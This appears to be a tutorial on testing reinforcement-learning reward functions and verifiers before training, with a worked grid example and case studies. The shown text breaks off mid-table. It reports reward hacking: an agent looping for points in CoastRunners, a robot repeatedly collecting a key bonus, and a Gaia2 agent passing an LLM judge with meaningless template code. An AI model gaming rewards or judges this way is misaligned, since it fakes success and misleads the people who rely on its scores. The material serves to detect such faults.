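# Testing reward code before training: unit tests, property checks and counterexample search

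## What reward code is and the three ways it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program called the reward code scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Reward code takes a state, an action, a whole record of behaviour or a written answer, and returns the number that training maximises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with producing champion-level Go and poker players, robot controllers, and language models that learned mathematics and coding partly in this way.

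The intended task is what the person who set the task wanted. Reward code is an attempt to express that as a program, and where the two differ, training follows the program. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task. The more common name is reward hacking, which the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) traces to flaws in either the reward function or the task specification.

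Discovering an exploit through a training run is slow. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) needed between half an hour and ten hours to train one policy on one set of robot tasks. They suggest in an appendix that evaluating what the code means before training could reduce this time. Calling a reward function on a few hand-made inputs takes well under a second.

### States, policies and returns

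Take a robot on a grid of squares. A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, where the key lies, whether the robot holds it. An action is one thing the robot can do next, such as moving a square or picking something up. A policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action, and it is the part that training changes. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states, actions and rewards in order. The reward r_t is the number that the code returns at step t, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

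G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the task is undiscounted and the return is simply the sum of the rewards. The value of a policy, J, is its average return.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of when a pair of reward functions is hackable. Let J₁ be the value under the reward code and J₂ the value under a "true" reward that captures the intended task. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that moving from π to π′ raises the value under the reward code but lowers it under the true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them treats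 all policies as equal. Over a finite set of policies, two reward functions can rank policies differently without being hackable. The definition is strict because it counts any such conflict, however small and however unlikely training is to reach it. A tester should therefore expect some disagreement between the reward code and the intended task, and should care mostly about how large it is and how easily training could find it.

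### Step-by-step rewards and verifiers

Reward code for control tasks (robots, games, simulated vehicles) usually returns a number at every time step. A sparse reward is given only at the goal, which an untrained agent may never reach by accident. A dense reward adds smaller amounts along the way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives +0.2 for picking up a key as a typical example. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a system for Minecraft, has a language model write one function of each kind. It keeps only the sign of each function's result and adds the two, with a weight of 1 for the sparse part and 0.1 for the dense part. Even with these weights, ten steps of positive dense reward add up to as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

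A verifier is reward code that determines whether a language model's answer or completed task counts as correct. It may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or run a submitted program on test inputs. It typically returns a single score, 1 or 0, after the model has finished.

Verifiers make two kinds of error. They can fail to reward correct behaviour (a false negative) or reward wrong behaviour as if it were correct (a false positive). Suppose the stored answer is "3/2" and the verifier compares text character by character. A model that answers "1.5" gets no reward, which is a false negative. If someone loosens the verifier to accept any response containing "3/2", a response that lists "1/2, 3/2, 5/2" earns full reward, which is a false positive. Both terms also apply to control tasks. False positives give rise to exploits, because training can turn a rare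 lucky error into a habit.

We can call either answer an error only if we have a way to determine the right verdict. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines the correct output of a test. It can be a person, a reference solution, a stated rule or another program. The stored "3/2" is the oracle for the model's answer, but it doesn't determine whether the verifier should accept "1.5". That requires an oracle for the verifier itself, which reward code often lacks.

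### How language models came to write reward code

People wrote reward functions by hand for decades. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal. In the autumn of 2023, two projects used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write reward functions instead.

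Text2Reward gives the model a one-sentence instruction, such as to push a chair to a marked position, and a compact description of the environment written as Python classes. It also provides a list of helper functions and, in one variant, a worked example from the most similar task in a library. The model returns a dense reward function. An interpreter runs it, and any error message goes back to the model for correction. After training, a user can watch a video of the result and ask for changes in plain language. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the trained policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on expert-written rewards.

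Eureka gives GPT-4 the source code of the simulated environment, with any reward code removed, and a task description such as "To open the cabinet door". GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka then trains a policy on each one that runs, scores the policies, and returns the best candidate to GPT-4 with a summary of how each component of the reward changed during training. A search repeats this for five rounds, so it can take 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, and the rewards they found beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

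The scoring depends on a fitness function, F, that people wrote beforehand. For the cabinet, F is 1 if the door has opened past a set position and 0 otherwise. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) calls F a human-engineered "oracle" and treats it as a limitation. The system in that paper works from a text description alone and uses language models to generate the performance measures as well as the rewards. This saves labour, but the same interpretation of the text may then shape both the reward and the measure used to judge it.

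Even a human-written F is only a stand-in for the intended task. Ma and colleagues had a person correct a simulated humanoid's running in words, without referring to F, and then showed videos to 20 users. A large majority preferred the corrected gait, although it was a bit slower, to the one from Eureka's best-scoring reward. By 2026, *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, by Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, listed seven systems like Eureka as a separate family, for rewards and training curricula written by language models.

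### A bug, a bad incentive and a misreading

A bug is a gap between what the writer of the code meant and what the code does. Some bugs raise an error when the code runs. Xie and colleagues checked 200 generated reward functions and found errors in 13% of those that GPT-4 wrote without an example and 10% of those it wrote with one: attributes of the wrong class, attributes that did not exist, mismatched array shapes and wrong packages. Feeding the error messages back to the model brought the rate close to zero. But they counted a function as correct if it ran without error, so the count leaves out bugs that raise no error, such as a bonus that the code gives fifty times when the writer meant to give it once.

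Reward code can also create a bad incentive, where the writer understands the task and the code does what the writer meant, but the reward still favours some other behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The scoring program worked correctly and the researchers understood the goal, but they assumed that the score would reflect it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

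In a misreading, the writer misunderstands the task, and the code correctly implements the wrong one. Instructions are often ambiguous enough to allow this. Xie and colleagues told their system to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, but didn't say which way up. After seeing the result, a user had to add that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the revised code produced the right pose.

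Sometimes the task description contradicts the fitness function F. Ma and colleagues used a robotics benchmark's official task descriptions where they could, and reprinted them in an appendix. In one description, a pair of robot hands must open a closed door, and in another they must close an open one. The fitness functions for both tasks define success as a door-handle distance below 0.5. Unless that variable means different things in the two environments, one of the descriptions is the opposite of what F rewards, and a model that followed it literally would write careful code for the wrong task.

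The three faults differ in what the writer of the code was thinking, so the same line can be a different fault depending on who wrote it. This matters for testing because it determines who can notice the fault. Writers can catch their own bugs because they know what they meant. They can catch a bad incentive if they work out how much reward rival behaviours would earn. But they can't catch their own misreading by checking the code against their own understanding, so they need an outside source to correct it.

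Some surprises in training have causes outside the reward code. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that game the training signal from agents that break constraints the designers thought the environment imposed, though they say their categories overlap somewhat. A robot that passes through a wall because of an error in the physics simulator may earn its reward even though the reward code is correct.

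### The key-and-exit task

A small example shows how a bug can hide a misreading. A robot stands on a grid that contains a key and an exit, and the instruction is "bring the key to the exit". The robot can move one square, pick up the key or drop it, and each of these takes one step. An episode ends when the robot reaches the exit, or after 100 steps. The direct route to the exit takes 10 steps. The route by way of the key takes 20, with the pick-up at step 5. There is no discounting. A language model, or a hurried person, might write this:

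```python
def reward(state, next_state):
    r = -0.05                       # small cost for every step
    if next_state.has_key and not state.has_key:
        r += 0.2                    # bonus for getting the key (once)
    if next_state.position == EXIT:
        r += 1.0                    # task complete
    return r
```

The code looks reasonable and runs without error. Its faults appear when one adds up what different behaviours earn.

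A robot that takes the intended route gets one pick-up bonus and the exit reward, and loses 0.05 for each of its 20 steps, so its total is 0.2 + 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.2. A robot that ignores the key and walks straight out takes only 10 steps and gets 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

A robot that never leaves gets an even higher return. It picks up the key at step 5, drops it at step 6, picks it up again at step 7, and continues until time runs out. It picks up the key 48 times, at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 99, so its return is 48 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.05 = 4.6. Each cycle of dropping and picking up the key adds 0.20 in reward and subtracts 0.10 in step penalties. Even a robot that repeated this cycle for 80 steps and then delivered the key at the last moment would get only 4.2, so the best policy under this code never delivers the key.

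The repeated bonus is a bug, because the comment in the code says "once" and the condition below it fires every time the robot goes from not holding the key to holding it. Had the writer really meant to pay for every pick-up, the same line would be a bad incentive. The cure is to remember whether the code has already paid the bonus. Wang and colleagues give their generated functions a small store for this purpose, which persists from step to step and resets between episodes:

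```python
    if next_state.has_key and not state.has_key and not memory["paid"]:
        r += 0.2
        memory["paid"] = True
```

| Behaviour | Steps | Pick-ups | Return, code as written | Return, one-time bonus | Key delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key, then exit | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| Exit without the key | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Drop and pick up until time runs out | 100 | 48 | 4.6 | −4.8 | no |

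With the one-time bonus, juggling falls from the best of the three behaviours to the worst, and the robot's best choice is now to walk out without the key. Wang and colleagues warn that a one-time bonus stops the accumulation but can still change which trajectory an agent prefers. Here the bonus is too small to make fetching the key worthwhile, because the detour's ten extra steps reduce the total reward by 0.5 and the bonus adds only 0.2.

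Raising the bonus would not reliably fix this. With a bonus of 0.6, the intended route earns 0.6 and walking straight out earns 0.5, so on this grid the robot would fetch the key and carry it to the exit. But it would keep the key only because dropping it takes an extra step. A robot that picked up the key, dropped it immediately and then left would earn 0.55, still more than one that never touched it. On a grid where the key was more than 12 steps out of the way, the robot would ignore it again.

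The error is in the last condition, which doesn't check whether the robot is carrying the key when it reaches the exit, although that is all the instruction requires. The code's writer thought the task was to reach the exit and that the key only helped the robot get there, an easy mistake for anyone used to puzzles where the key opens a door. The code correctly implements that reading. A test based on the same reading could assert that a robot earns the completion reward for reaching the exit without the key, and the code would pass it.

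## Writing unit tests for a reward function

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Reward functions suit unit testing because most are small and can be tested without a training run. The hard part is supplying the expected answer, which for the more useful tests requires understanding the task.

Below are five tests for the reward code of the key-and-exit task. The first requires no knowledge of the task, and the last requires the most. A `State` holds the robot's position and whether it has the key, and the names in capitals stand for positions, steps and routes that the tester entered by hand.

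```python
def total(path):                     # path: the states of one run, in order
    return sum(reward(a, b) for a, b in zip(path, path[1:]))

def test_runs():
    reward(State(START, False), State(NEXT_SQUARE, False))

def test_type_and_range():
    for before, after in SAMPLE_STEPS:
        r = reward(before, after)
        assert isinstance(r, float) and -0.05 <= r <= 1.0

def test_first_pickup():
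    r = reward(State(KEY, False), State(KEY, True))
    assert abs(r - 0.15) < 1e-9      # 0.2 bonus minus 0.05 step cost

def test_order():
    assert total(FETCH_AND_EXIT) > total(WANDER)

def test_spoiled_delivery():
    assert reward(*FETCH_AND_EXIT[-2:]) > 0   # last step, with the key
    assert reward(*DROPPED[-2:]) <= 0         # last step, without it
```

`FETCH_AND_EXIT` is the intended 20-step route. In `WANDER`, the robot roams for 100 steps and touches neither the key nor the exit. `DROPPED` is the same route as `FETCH_AND_EXIT`, except that the robot puts the key down just before it leaves.

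The code under test has two faults. It gives the pick-up bonus on every pick-up, and it gives the exit reward even if the robot doesn't have the key. Four of the five tests still pass. The table also shows the results when `test_order` uses a different bad route, and when the bonus is already fixed.

| Test | Code as written | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | pass | pass |
| Returns a number in range | pass | pass |
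| First pick-up earns 0.15 | pass | pass |
| Delivering beats wandering | pass (0.2 against −5.0) | pass (0.2 against −5.0) |
| Same test, with juggling the key as the bad route | fail (0.2 against 4.6) | pass (0.2 against −4.8) |
| Same test, with walking out without the key | fail (0.2 against 0.5) | fail (0.2 against 0.5) |
| Spoiled delivery earns no exit reward | fail | fail |

The order test catches the loop only if someone thought to include the loop. Wandering is an obvious bad behaviour to try, but it doesn't expose the bug. A tester who thinks of a robot that picks up the same key 48 times has nearly found the bug before running anything.

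### Code that runs and returns a number

Most published systems for generating reward code run only the first two tests. LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls built to work from a text description alone, uses what they call basic unit tests to check that the generated function executes and that its output has the right type and shape. If the function fails, the system sends feedback to the model that wrote it and requests a correction.

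*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, which also executes each new function before training. But CARD discards a function that fails and asks the model for a new one, up to ten times. Sun and colleagues worry that a model that sees the error message may change the reward's logic to remove the error. The worry is reasonable, because if the code refers to an attribute that doesn't exist, the model can make it run by deleting the condition that uses the attribute. The reward then ignores what the condition was meant to check.

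These tests are useful because generated code often fails them. When Sun and colleagues reran the Text2Reward method with a later version of GPT-4 and no worked example, 48% of the functions failed to execute, usually because they had undefined variables or didn't follow the required template. The failure rate was 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD.

The expected result of the first test comes from the Python interpreter, and that of the second comes from the training software's interface, so neither depends on the task. Both tests can therefore find bugs, but not bad incentives or misreadings. A limit on the reward's range can expose a few more bugs, such as a wrong sign or a distance in millimetres instead of metres. It doesn't expose the juggling, because no single step of the loop earns more than 0.15.

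A reward function can pass basic tests and still train a poor policy, as LEARN-Opt's results show. Cardenoso and Caarls ran their system and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks, using a small, cheap language model. Averaged over the ten runs, the final rewards from both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default on three of the five tasks, but its good and bad rewards had all passed the same basic tests.

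### Expected values for chosen cases

The next kind of test checks that a particular input earns the expected reward. For example, `test_first_pickup` would fail if someone had typed 2.0 for 0.2 or reversed the condition. The expected value has to come from a person or a written specification. If it comes from someone who understands the task, the test can also reveal that the programmer misread the task. A test with an expected value of −0.05 for reaching the exit without the key fails on the faulty code, which returns 0.95. But a test writer who also thinks the key is optional would set the expected value to 0.95, and the test would pass.

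Tests of single steps are poor at finding bad incentives. In CoastRunners, each target gave the points the game's designers had assigned it, so a test that hit one target and checked the score would have passed. The bad incentive came from the total points a player could collect over many laps of the lagoon.

For a verifier, the natural case to label is a whole attempt with a known verdict. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, applied this to τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model uses tools to carry out a simulated user's requests. Its reward function compares the final state of a database with the state that a reference solution would have produced, and it looks for certain strings in the model's reply. Chen's labelled cases, which he calls known-answer controls, are simple:

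- An episode in which the agent does nothing must fail.
- An episode in which the agent says the right things but never changes the database must fail.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An answer with an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

The first two guard against false positives and the other two against false negatives. Anyone with a reference solution can write all four in a few minutes, without first working out how an agent might cheat.

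Chen combined these controls with five rules about what a call to the reward function may do to the database, which are properties in the sense of the next section. To test the checks, he deliberately introduced seven kinds of defect, including a reward function that passes everything. The checks detected the defect in 54 of 57 combinations of defect and target, and they raised no false alarms on the repaired reward function. The three misses were the same defect on three targets. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, which makes a high detection rate easier to reach, and the method didn't transfer when he tried it on a second benchmark. Still, the procedure is easy to copy. For example, if someone changes the pick-up bonus from 0.2 to 2.0 and every test still passes, no test covers the bonus.

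The same audit found a real defect. τ-bench's reward function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in it, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The score it returns is correct because it records the agent's state first. But Chen's own evaluation software scored each episode a second time after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution, so even an agent that had done nothing would have matched it. The stored labels showed 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, he got 2,883 passes, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction also changed which agent performed best. Chen treats the fault as an integration failure, since the benchmark's own runner reads the score only once and gets the right value.

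A test that calls the function only once can't find this sort of bug. The repaired key-and-exit code can have a minor version of it, because its record of having given the bonus persists between calls. If a tester scores two routes without clearing that record, the second earns no bonus, so the intended route may score 0 instead of 0.2.

### Comparing whole trajectories

In a trajectory test, the tester picks two trajectories, A and B, such that people clearly prefer B, and requires that B's return exceed A's. The test relies only on this comparison because people can easily say that arriving is better than crashing, but find it hard to say what number a drive across town should earn.

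Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test on published reward functions as one of eight sanity checks they applied to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. A reward for progress can do this whenever the reward for half a trip outweighs the collision penalty.

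The two functions that passed still failed a finer version of the test, which asks how much risk the reward tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. At some value of p, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

As an invented example, suppose a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90. Then p is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. Counting the half trip before the collision, the car covers 9.5 trip lengths per crash, and any policy that crashes less often than this earns more than one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues converted this figure to kilometres per collision for each of nine published rewards and compared it with accident statistics. Even under the most cautious reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough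 estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still earn as much as one that stays parked. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, and they say it would be unfair to judge that one by real-world standards.

Knox and colleagues argue that the reward defines the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. They accept that a heavy collision penalty can teach a policy early in training never to move. Instead of making the reward lenient, they would start from a better policy, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value during training. That seems right for a reward meant to describe good driving. If the penalty changes during training, the most important version to test is the one the final policy trains on.

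Some of the other sanity checks only require reading the code and its documentation. One is whether the reward encourages a style of driving as well as outcomes. It did in 13 of the 19 papers, for example by favouring staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Other checks are whether the reward leaves out any outcomes or counts any twice. Knox and colleagues also treat it as a warning if the designers tuned the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well, because the result may suit only the algorithm and training time they used. All eight groups that described their design process to them had tuned their rewards this way.

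In the driving papers, these checks mostly found bad incentives. The designers surely knew that a crash is worse than a parked car, but simple arithmetic on two imagined drives showed that their rewards didn't reflect this. The same arithmetic can also expose bugs that build up over time, as well as misreadings of the task, provided that the person ranking the trajectories has read the task correctly.

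One way to find bad trajectories that nobody imagined requires a trained agent. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recording of undesirable behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Cutting one drop-and-pick-up cycle from a recording of the juggling robot would lower its return by 0.10, which points to the repeated bonus.

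CARD automates the comparison. Its first reward function goes straight to training, because no trajectories exist yet. The system records 100 trajectories per round of training, and the benchmark's own success signal says which of them completed the task. When the language model rewrites the reward, CARD recomputes the rewards along the old recordings with the new code. Sun and colleagues define a reward function as order-preserving if

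min over successes of (1/|τ|)·Σ γᵗ·r_t > max over failures of (1/|τ|)·Σ γᵗ·r_t

where |τ| is the number of steps in trajectory τ. In words, the worst success must earn more per step than the best failure. In practice CARD is more lenient and requires only that successes outrank failures more than 80% of the time. A function that falls short gets no training run. Instead the model receives the success-over-failure rate and the details of two trajectories, and tries again.

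After two rounds of rewriting, CARD's rewards produced better policies than expert-written rewards on 3 of 12 robot manipulation tasks and comparable ones on 7. CARD used about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Each skipped training run saved between half an hour and four hours. On the door-unlocking task, the first rewrite had no effect. After feedback about the order of trajectories, the model added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. Sun and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn on three tasks, and performance dropped each time. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how often the trajectory test caught or missed rewards that would have trained badly.

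The rule can miss exploits that involve loops. Sun and colleagues divide by the number of steps because episodes often end at success, so a long failure can collect more reward than a short success just by lasting longer. But training maximises the sum, so a failure that earns more this way is an exploit. If the bonus in the faulty key-and-exit code were 0.11 instead of 0.2, delivering the key would earn 0.11 in total, or 0.0055 per step, while juggling would earn 0.28 in total but only 0.0028 per step. The pair would pass CARD's test, but training would still favour juggling. Testers who use the rule should also compare total rewards.

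CARD also needs at least one success to compare with. With the original bonus of 0.2, a well-trained robot would juggle the key in every episode, so the recordings would contain only failures. A tester would then have to add a hand-made success, such as the 20-step route.

### Spoiling a correct solution

The last kind of test makes a small change to behaviour that is known to be correct. The reward code should give the same reward if the change is irrelevant, but stop giving it if the change breaks the solution. `test_spoiled_delivery` breaks the solution by removing the key near the end of the route.

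*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used the method on the verifier for its benchmark, which tests language-model agents on a simulated phone with email, chats, a calendar and other apps. For each task, annotators write down the reference actions, the shortest series of state-changing actions that completes it. The verifier first checks that the agent used the same tools, the same number of times, as the reference actions do. Then it tries to match each reference action with one of the agent's. Some details must agree exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, a second language model, the judge, decides whether the agent's message is equivalent to the reference. The verifier also checks timing and whether each action came after those it depends on.

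The developers made "unit" tests by changing the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the solution valid or invalidate it, then checking that the verifier's verdict agreed. Examples are easy to derive from the verifier's own rules. Swapping two independent actions should not change the verdict, and replying to the wrong email should turn a pass into a failure.

The expected result of each test comes from the annotator's reference solution and the tester's judgement of how each change affects it. Such tests are good at finding bugs in the matching code. They can also expose a misreading by the verifier's programmer if the annotator understood the task better, but any misreading by the annotator carries over into the tests. Gaia2's verifier assumes only one set of actions is right, so an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the annotator used Chats.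 If the user would have accepted either app, this failure is a false negative, and no perturbation test will find it as long as the tester makes the same assumption.

Froger and colleagues acknowledge that these checks "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that a perturbed reference solution may look unlike anything a real agent does. So they also had people label 450 trajectories from agents built on various models, and compared the labels with the verdicts. As a baseline, they gave the same judge model all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

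| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that people also judged successful, so it falls as false positives increase. Almost half of the trajectories that the judge alone accepted were false positives, compared with 1% for the full verifier. Recall is the share of true successes that the verifier accepted. The full verifier rejected 5% of true successes.

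An earlier version of this verifier nevertheless failed badly when Froger and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. The agent found an exploit in the search tasks, where the only state-changing action is the final message to the user, so a pass depends largely on the judge's assessment of that message. The agent learned to fill the message with strings of increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them. In one example, the user wanted to know which contact appeared most often in the calendar. The reply was a long series of nested template conditions that never named anyone, and it passed. The developers then added a check on the general style of messages, the same for every task, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

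*ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same verifier, confirms that the developers added the extra check after they saw the hacking. But neither paper dates the unit tests, so we can't tell whether the tests were already in place and missed the exploit or the team wrote them later. The tests seem unlikely to have caught it, because someone who perturbs a correct message will change a name or a date, or reword a sentence, and is unlikely to think of replacing the answer with template code.

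The 450 labelled trajectories cover a wider range of behaviour because real agents produced them. But an agent that is only attempting the task isn't rewarded for writing messages that confuse the judge. Training can reward such messages, so a precision of 0.99 on ordinary attempts may not hold once the verifier becomes the reward.

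## Stating properties that must hold for every state

A property is a statement that should hold for every input of a given kind, such as "no step earns more than 1". The tester writes this one rule instead of listing inputs with an expected value for each, and the rule serves as the test oracle. Properties need less foresight than the order test, which caught the juggling robot only when the tester had already thought of juggling.

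In property-based testing, the tester writes the property as a function that returns true or false, and a library calls it on several hundred inputs from a generator, a small program that makes up states. One failing input refutes the property, but the property may still be false even if every input passes. On a small grid, the tester can try every possible step, and if they all pass, the property is proven for that grid.

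*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers rewards for self-driving cars, and the only general validation method it found was a manual list of sanity checks by Knox and colleagues. It considers some of these, such as checking whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving, which is a reason to automate such checks.

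### A catalogue for reward code

The five properties below apply to many control tasks. In the checks, `STEPS` holds every pair of states that a single action connects, and `total` adds up the rewards along a path, as before.

The reward should be a finite number within known limits: |r(s, s′)| ≤ R for every step from s to s′ that can occur.

```python
for s, s2 in STEPS:
    r = reward(s, s2)
    assert math.isfinite(r) and abs(r) <= 1.0
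```

A reward of 1/distance breaks this rule when the robot touches the object, and some numerical libraries return infinity there without raising an error. The rule needs the words "that can occur" because a generator that pairs states at random may produce a robot that picks up the key and arrives at the exit in the same step. The key-and-exit code returns 1.15 for that pair, but the failure is a false alarm because no action leads from one state to the other.

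Changes that don't matter to the task should not affect the reward. If m is such a change, for example mirroring the whole grid, then r(m(s), m(s′)) = r(s, s′).

```python
for s, s2 in STEPS:
    before = reward(s, s2)
    with mirrored_grid():                # moves the walls, key and exit too
        assert reward(mirror(s), mirror(s2)) == before
```

This finds swapped coordinates, a wrong sign on one axis and positions that someone typed in for one particular map.

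A step that makes more progress should never receive a lower reward. If the robot can step from state s to either a or b, and a is at least as far along as b, then r(s, a) ≥ r(s, b).

```python
for s, a, b in CHOICES:                  # a and b are both one step from s
    if ahead(a, b):
        assert reward(s, a) >= reward(s, b)
```

The tester has to write `ahead`. For the key-and-exit code, an obvious version compares two moves that don't change whether the robot has the key, and counts the one that ends nearer the exit as further along.

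Any path that returns to its starting state, so that s_k = s_0, should have a total reward of at most zero: r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(k−1) ≤ 0.

```python
for loop in LOOPS:                       # each ends in the state it began in
    assert total(loop) <= 0
```

Knox and colleagues describe a common case in which an agent moves in circles, repeatedly collecting a reward for progress without reaching the goal. The tester can list short loops by hand or find them with a graph algorithm.

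Finally, finishing the task should yield a higher return than any run that stalls by continuing until time runs out: G(finish) > max G(stall).

```python
assert total(REFERENCE_RUN) > best_stall(steps=100)
```

On a small grid, `best_stall` can work backwards from the last step to find the highest return of any path that avoids the exit. A quicker but cruder upper bound is the number of steps times the highest reward for a step that doesn't end the episode. For the key-and-exit code, this bound is 100 × 0.15 = 15 both before and after the bonus is fixed, so a check that used it would reject the repaired version as well.

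The stalling check overlaps with the loop check but doesn't replace it. A robot that collects fifty different coins and never finishes the task doesn't return to an earlier state, so the loop check misses it. The loop check does flag a loop that gains 0.001 reward per pass, though the total may never be large enough to be worth exploiting.

### Potential-based shaping

The theory behind the loop property concerns reward shaping, which adds extra rewards, F, to a task reward, r, to guide learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged and traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards of the wrong form.

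Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use a bicycle example to illustrate the problem. Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

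The cure is to make the learner give back what it gained. Assign each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the discounted change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the bicycle's track, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 for each step forward, but now each step back loses 3. Going one step forward and one step back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

This works for whole trajectories because the terms cancel. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

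[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ·[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²·[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second −γΦ(s_1). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s_2) and the third −γ²Φ(s_2). Only the two ends are left. For a trajectory of N steps,

G(with shaping) = G(without shaping) + γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The last term is the same for every trajectory that starts in s_0, so it can't affect which policy is best. The term γᴺ·Φ(s_N) can, because it depends on where the trajectory ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, and with γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the learner prefers the worse ending.

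Grześ therefore requires Φ(s_N) = 0 in whatever state a trajectory stops, even if it stops because time ran out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in trajectories that pass through it. His earlier remedy of giving no shaping reward on the final step doesn't work, because the potential may already differ between the states just before the end.

If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, shaping changes the value of every policy from a given start state by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). Adding F therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, including which are best. Ng and colleagues also show that any added reward without this potential form may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

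The theorem guarantees only that adding F does not change which policies are optimal. It does not guarantee that r describes the intended task or that shaping will speed up learning. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the optimal policy, which is what training is meant to find.

To use the result as a test, the code has to keep F separate from r. Eight of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely used shaping, and none of them described such a separation. If the code does separate them, the check is short:

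```python
for path in COMPLETE_RUNS:
    f = sum(GAMMA**t * shaping(a, b)
            for t, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(path, path[1:])))
    assert abs(f + phi(path[0])) < 1e-9  # what is left should be -phi(start)
```

With discounting, this check is safer than the simple loop check. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the robot stands 10 squares away, and γ = 0.99. Standing still then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, which looks like an exploitable loop. But the discounted total stays below 10 however long the robot waits, and walking to the goal earns 10 under the same formula, so the shaping gives the robot no reason to wait.

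### The properties on the key-and-exit task

In the key-and-exit code, each cycle of picking up and dropping the key gives a net reward of 0.10, so the loop property fails. A check of all two-step loops finds this even if no one has thought of the exploit beforehand.

| Property | Code as written | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|
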